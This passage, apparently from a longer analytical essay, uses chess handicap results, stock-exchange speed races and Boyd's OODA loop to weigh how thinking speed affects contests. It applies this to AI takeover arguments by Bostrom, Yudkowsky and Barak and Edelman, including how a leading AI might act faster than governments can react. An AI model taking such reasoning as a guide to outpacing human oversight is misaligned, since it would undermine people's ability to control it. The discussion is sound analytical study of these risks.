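| Knight | Blitz | Nakamura | Won 14–2 |
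| Rook | Blitz | Nakamura | Won 9.5–4.5 |
| Rook | Blitz | Top-50 grandmasters | Scored 75% |
| Rook | Slow | Players rated 2166 on average | Scored 71% |
| Two knights | Slow | Five games, mostly against young players | Scored 50% |
| Queen for a knight | Blitz, no extra seconds | Titled players | Scored over 86% |
| Queen for a knight | Blitz, one extra second per move | Xiong | Lost 14–20 |
| Queen | Bullet | Nakamura | Drew the match |

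A contributor to *Does Leela Odds bots know to play in a different way* suggests that a bot starting without its queen might be evenly matched with a grandmaster in bullet, an international master in blitz or a FIDE master in rapid chess. The titles run from strongest to weakest and the formats from fastest to slowest, so weaker players would need more thinking time to keep the game even. *Intermediate Superintelligence* claimed that no computer could give the human champion a queen and win. That may still be true in slow chess, but it is no longer clear in bullet.

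Time matters so much partly because a player who starts a rook ahead can lose the advantage through a single serious mistake. A player with a 1 per cent chance of such a mistake on each move has a 49 per cent chance of playing 70 moves without making one. If time pressure raises the risk to 2 per cent per move, that chance falls to 24 per cent. In Jerusalem, everyone who won a game with an extra rook had an accuracy of at least 97 per cent on Lichess's measure, and some players lost with 90 to 92 per cent.

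The people who won mostly did so by simplifying the position. A reader of *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* who had played only about 15 ordinary chess games eventually beat Leela when it started without its bishops and knights. The reader exchanged pieces until Leela had so few moves left that the reader could check each one. Greater skill is less useful to a side with few options, and a weaker side with more resources can sometimes take those options away.

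Handicap chess is in some ways an easy test for the machine. The rules never change, both players can see the whole board, and the human cannot ask for help. Leela has also practiced exploiting human mistakes by training extensively against programs that imitate human players. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* says that the statistics it reports probably make Leela look stronger than it is. But the games still show that a large material advantage does not always defeat greater skill, and that the less skilled player may need a lot of time to use that advantage.

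### When only the first one wins

In a race, the first to finish may take the whole prize, so a tiny lead can be worth as much as a large one. The trading races described earlier are an extreme example. Aquilina and colleagues measured them using nine weeks of messages sent to and from the London Stock Exchange in 2015. The messages included failed attempts to trade, so the researchers could see who lost each race as well as who won.

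The winner beat the runner-up by an average of 79 millionths of a second, for an average prize of only about £2. Six firms won 82 per cent of the races, and their speed gave them a lasting advantage over everyone else.

However, no firm in the group had a decisive lead. In races for the largest companies' shares, the most successful firm won 21 per cent and came second in another 18 per cent. Its closest rivals had invested in speed too. Luck also mattered, because random delays inside the exchange let the later message win about 4 per cent of the time. In about 20 per cent of races, the winner's trade was losing money a second later.

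The value of being faster also depends on the exchange's rules. Exchanges usually process requests one at a time, so a tiny lead can decide who gets the trade. If an exchange instead collected orders for a short interval and matched them all together, a trader would usually gain nothing by being a few millionths of a second faster. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that removing the races would reduce investors' cost of trading by 17 per cent.

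Longer races favour the faster side more strongly, for the same reason that longer matches favour the better player. Suppose each side has a constant chance per hour of making its next discovery, and one side's chance is twice the other's. The faster side finishes first two-thirds of the time if the project needs one discovery, and 94 per cent of the time if it needs ten, made one after another.

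OpenAI began work on its Navier–Stokes proof only after hearing rumours of other people's progress, and the proof shows how quickly a late starter can move. But in most races the winner doesn't get everything. The slower scientific teams that Hill and Stein studied still received a large share of the citations, so a team that often comes second can stay in the competition.

### Setting the pace

A faster side can gain even more if it controls how quickly the situation changes. Suppose a plan becomes useless whenever the situation changes, and each side then has to make a new one. One side needs a minute to do this and the other needs ten. They have a usable plan for the following shares of the time:

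| Time between changes | Faster side | Slower side | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 98% | 83% | 15 points |
| 20 minutes | 95% | 50% | 45 points |
| 10 minutes | 90% | 0% | 90 points |
| 2 minutes | 50% | 0% | 50 points |
| 1 minute | 0% | 0% | 0 points |

The gap grows and then shrinks as changes become more frequent, just as it did for the two agents that differed only in speed. If the faster side sets the pace, it can choose the rate of change that gives it the largest lead. In this example, that means changing the situation every ten minutes, just often enough to make all its rival's plans useless. If the slower side sets the pace, it should avoid changes for as long as it can.

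The US Air Force colonel John Boyd built a theory of conflict around this idea. He described decision-making as a repeated cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, known as the OODA loop. In *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*, a set of briefings published after his death, Boyd (2018) advises a commander to compress his own time and stretch out his opponent's. The opponent then keeps reacting to situations that have already changed. *Colonel John Boyd's Thoughts on Disruption* describes the result as capturing the initiative, because the slower side has to start its cycle again after each move.

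One of Boyd's examples is the Mongol army under Genghis Khan, which defeated larger forces although its units were widely scattered. Boyd thought it could do this because it decided and acted faster than its enemies. But he also credited the Mongols with better communications, intelligence and leadership, so the example cannot show how much of their success came from speed.

INFORMS (2010), an operations research society, calls the common summary of Boyd's theory, that the shorter loop always wins, an over-simplification. Boyd listed variety, harmony and initiative alongside rapidity. He argued that Napoleon's early campaigns had these qualities, but that as emperor Napoleon came to rely on massed artillery and dense infantry columns, and suffered crippling losses. In the table, too, the faster side benefits from the extra time only if its plans are good.

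The slower side can also avoid much of the harm. It can prepare responses in advance or let its local units act without waiting for instructions. Large organisations observe, plan and act at the same time, so they don't have to finish a full cycle before responding. A side may also be able to change the rules so that speed matters less, as an exchange would by matching buy and sell orders in batches.

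### Bostrom on the speed of the lead

Bostrom's argument for a decisive strategic advantage depends on how long AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and on how far the leading project is ahead of its competitors. If the change takes days or weeks, the leader will probably complete it before any competitor reaches the same stage, but if it takes many years, several projects will probably go through it together.

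The same lead in time gives a larger lead in ability when AI improves faster. Suppose a competitor is six months behind. If AI ability, by whatever measure, doubles every year, the leader is 1.4 times as capable. If it doubles every month, the leader is 64 times as capable.

The time that thinking takes affects how fast that doubling can be. AI systems that do research faster than people do can spend less time deliberating, but they still have to wait for training runs and new chips, and further improvements may get harder to find. The chess results do not show how quickly designing better AI gets harder, so this premise remains unresolved.

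Bostrom's argument also requires that the leader can turn greater ability into control before others stop it. Only part of this premise concerns deliberation. The experiments with AI agents in live games suggest that a capable side may achieve very little if it reacts too slowly, and human institutions often react slowly. Separately, ability can make up for a lack of resources in the gambler's ruin, but only if the better side keeps its edge and its rivals cannot use their resources to remove that edge.

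### Yudkowsky on speed and better thinking

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) sets out three views of what happens when an AI improves itself. On one view, each gain in ability takes exponentially more computing power, so progress soon fizzles out. On another, AI speeds up growth gradually as it becomes a larger part of the world economy. On the third, which Yudkowsky defends, each improvement makes the next one easier to find, and a single system's intelligence grows very fast.

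The first view assumes that most interesting problems have exponentially large search spaces. Earlier findings support this assumption only for agents that keep using the same method. Yudkowsky's own view holds only if AI can keep finding better methods for designing AI, and success in chess is not evidence that it can.

He values speed because many steps of thought and discovery have to happen in order, and adding researchers does not help much with those. A neuron fires at most about 100 times per second, so anything a person does in one second can involve only about 100 steps in a row. A 2013 processor could perform about 10¹⁴ steps in a row in a day. These steps are much simpler than human thoughts, so the comparison is weak evidence of how fast an AI would think, but it shows how much room there is for long chains of reasoning.

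Yudkowsky expected better algorithms to matter more than faster hardware, which he considered unlikely to be a key factor throughout an intelligence explosion. Better algorithms can shorten thinking, so the finding that thinking takes time is not a strong objection to his argument.

Yudkowsky took more seriously the objection that a fast thinker would have to wait for slow instruments and machines. He replied that most laboratories close overnight, so their researchers must be limiting their progress more than their equipment is. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a laboratory that uses its equipment for eight hours a day could at most triple that use by running 24 hours a day, and some experiments already continue overnight. He also argued that once instruments became the main obstacle, people or AIs would invest in faster ones, but he accepted that building them would take time.

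Yudkowsky wrote that if pure thought could solve protein structure prediction, molecular nanotechnology would likely follow very soon. AlphaFold 2 later predicted many structures accurately, but the kind of nanotechnology he had in mind has not followed. This partial test is evidence that solving one hard intellectual problem can leave many others to solve. It does not refute his claim about a superintelligent AI, which could also work on the remaining problems.

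Yudkowsky also asked when AI would start causing events too fast for humans to react to. He estimated that governments need weeks or months to react, and individuals need seconds or minutes. The findings on time pressure apply here because a side that thinks faster gains most when its opponents no longer have time to think well.

### People with AI assistance

Barak and Edelman reply that an AI trying to gain control would face people with AI tools of their own, rather than people as they are today. They imagine a firm with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers competing with a firm run entirely by AI. They expect the AI chief executive to have little or no advantage.

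Their reason is that long-term plans are unpredictable, and would be even if thinking took no time. They also expect most of AI's useful power to come from systems that do short tasks, such as writing software or carrying out trades. If so, people could have most of that power without building an AI that pursues long-term goals.

Chess gives some support to the idea that assistance can make a contest even. Understanding AI's review points out that someone who follows the advice of a copy of their opponent's engine has about an even chance of winning. But the person contributes nothing. Barak and Edelman note that teams of people and engines consistently beat engines alone in the 1990s and 2000s, and that no major tournament for such teams seems to have taken place since AlphaZero appeared. They presume that the humans would now be superfluous.

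Assistance also takes time if a person reviews every suggestion. Suppose an AI makes a decision in one minute and a person takes another nine to check it. The AI alone acts ten times as fast as the person with the same AI. The delay hardly matters for a ten-year business plan, the kind of decision Barak and Edelman have in mind, but it could lose the person a contest in which the situation changes every ten minutes.

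But people do not have to review every decision. They can set goals and limits in advance and let their AI tools act quickly within them. In Pan and colleagues' experiment, a slow model working between games improved a fast model's play, which suggests that this approach can work. It requires people to foresee the situations their tools will face and to specify the right goals, and it works less well when something unexpected happens.

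The assistance also has to come from an AI that is nearly as good as the opponent. The question in Understanding AI's critical review of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is therefore whether the best AI will become dramatically smarter than people advised by the second-best. The review predicts that the first superhuman AI will be only slightly more intelligent than the smartest people, and that rival companies will catch up within a few months. In the book, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligent AI would take over. According to the review, they expect AI to transform people's control over the physical world in months rather than decades.

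Thinking faster can make even a lead of a few months decisive without improving any single decision, because more decisions fit into that time. Suppose the leading AI wins each round with probability 0.55 and keeps this edge for three months. If each round takes a month, it wins a majority of the rounds 57 per cent of the time. If each takes a day, it does so 83 per cent of the time, and if each takes an hour, it almost always does.

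But this requires results to arrive as fast as the AI can make decisions. A trading firm may learn within a second whether it was right, while a company that builds a factory may wait years. According to the review, military conflicts, elections and biology are too complex to predict by thought alone, so progress in these areas depends on slow trials. Where that is true, a lead of a few months leaves time for only a few trials, and people advised by the second-best AI may catch up before the leader's advantage has had much effect.

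The review also points out that Enrico Fermi and Alan Turing helped the Allies win the Second World War without gaining much political power. The government controlled the factories and armies that made their ideas useful. Their example is good evidence that intelligence alone does not bring power, but it is weaker evidence about a machine that can run many copies of itself and act much faster than the people in charge. Also, neither Fermi nor Turing is known to have wanted to take over.
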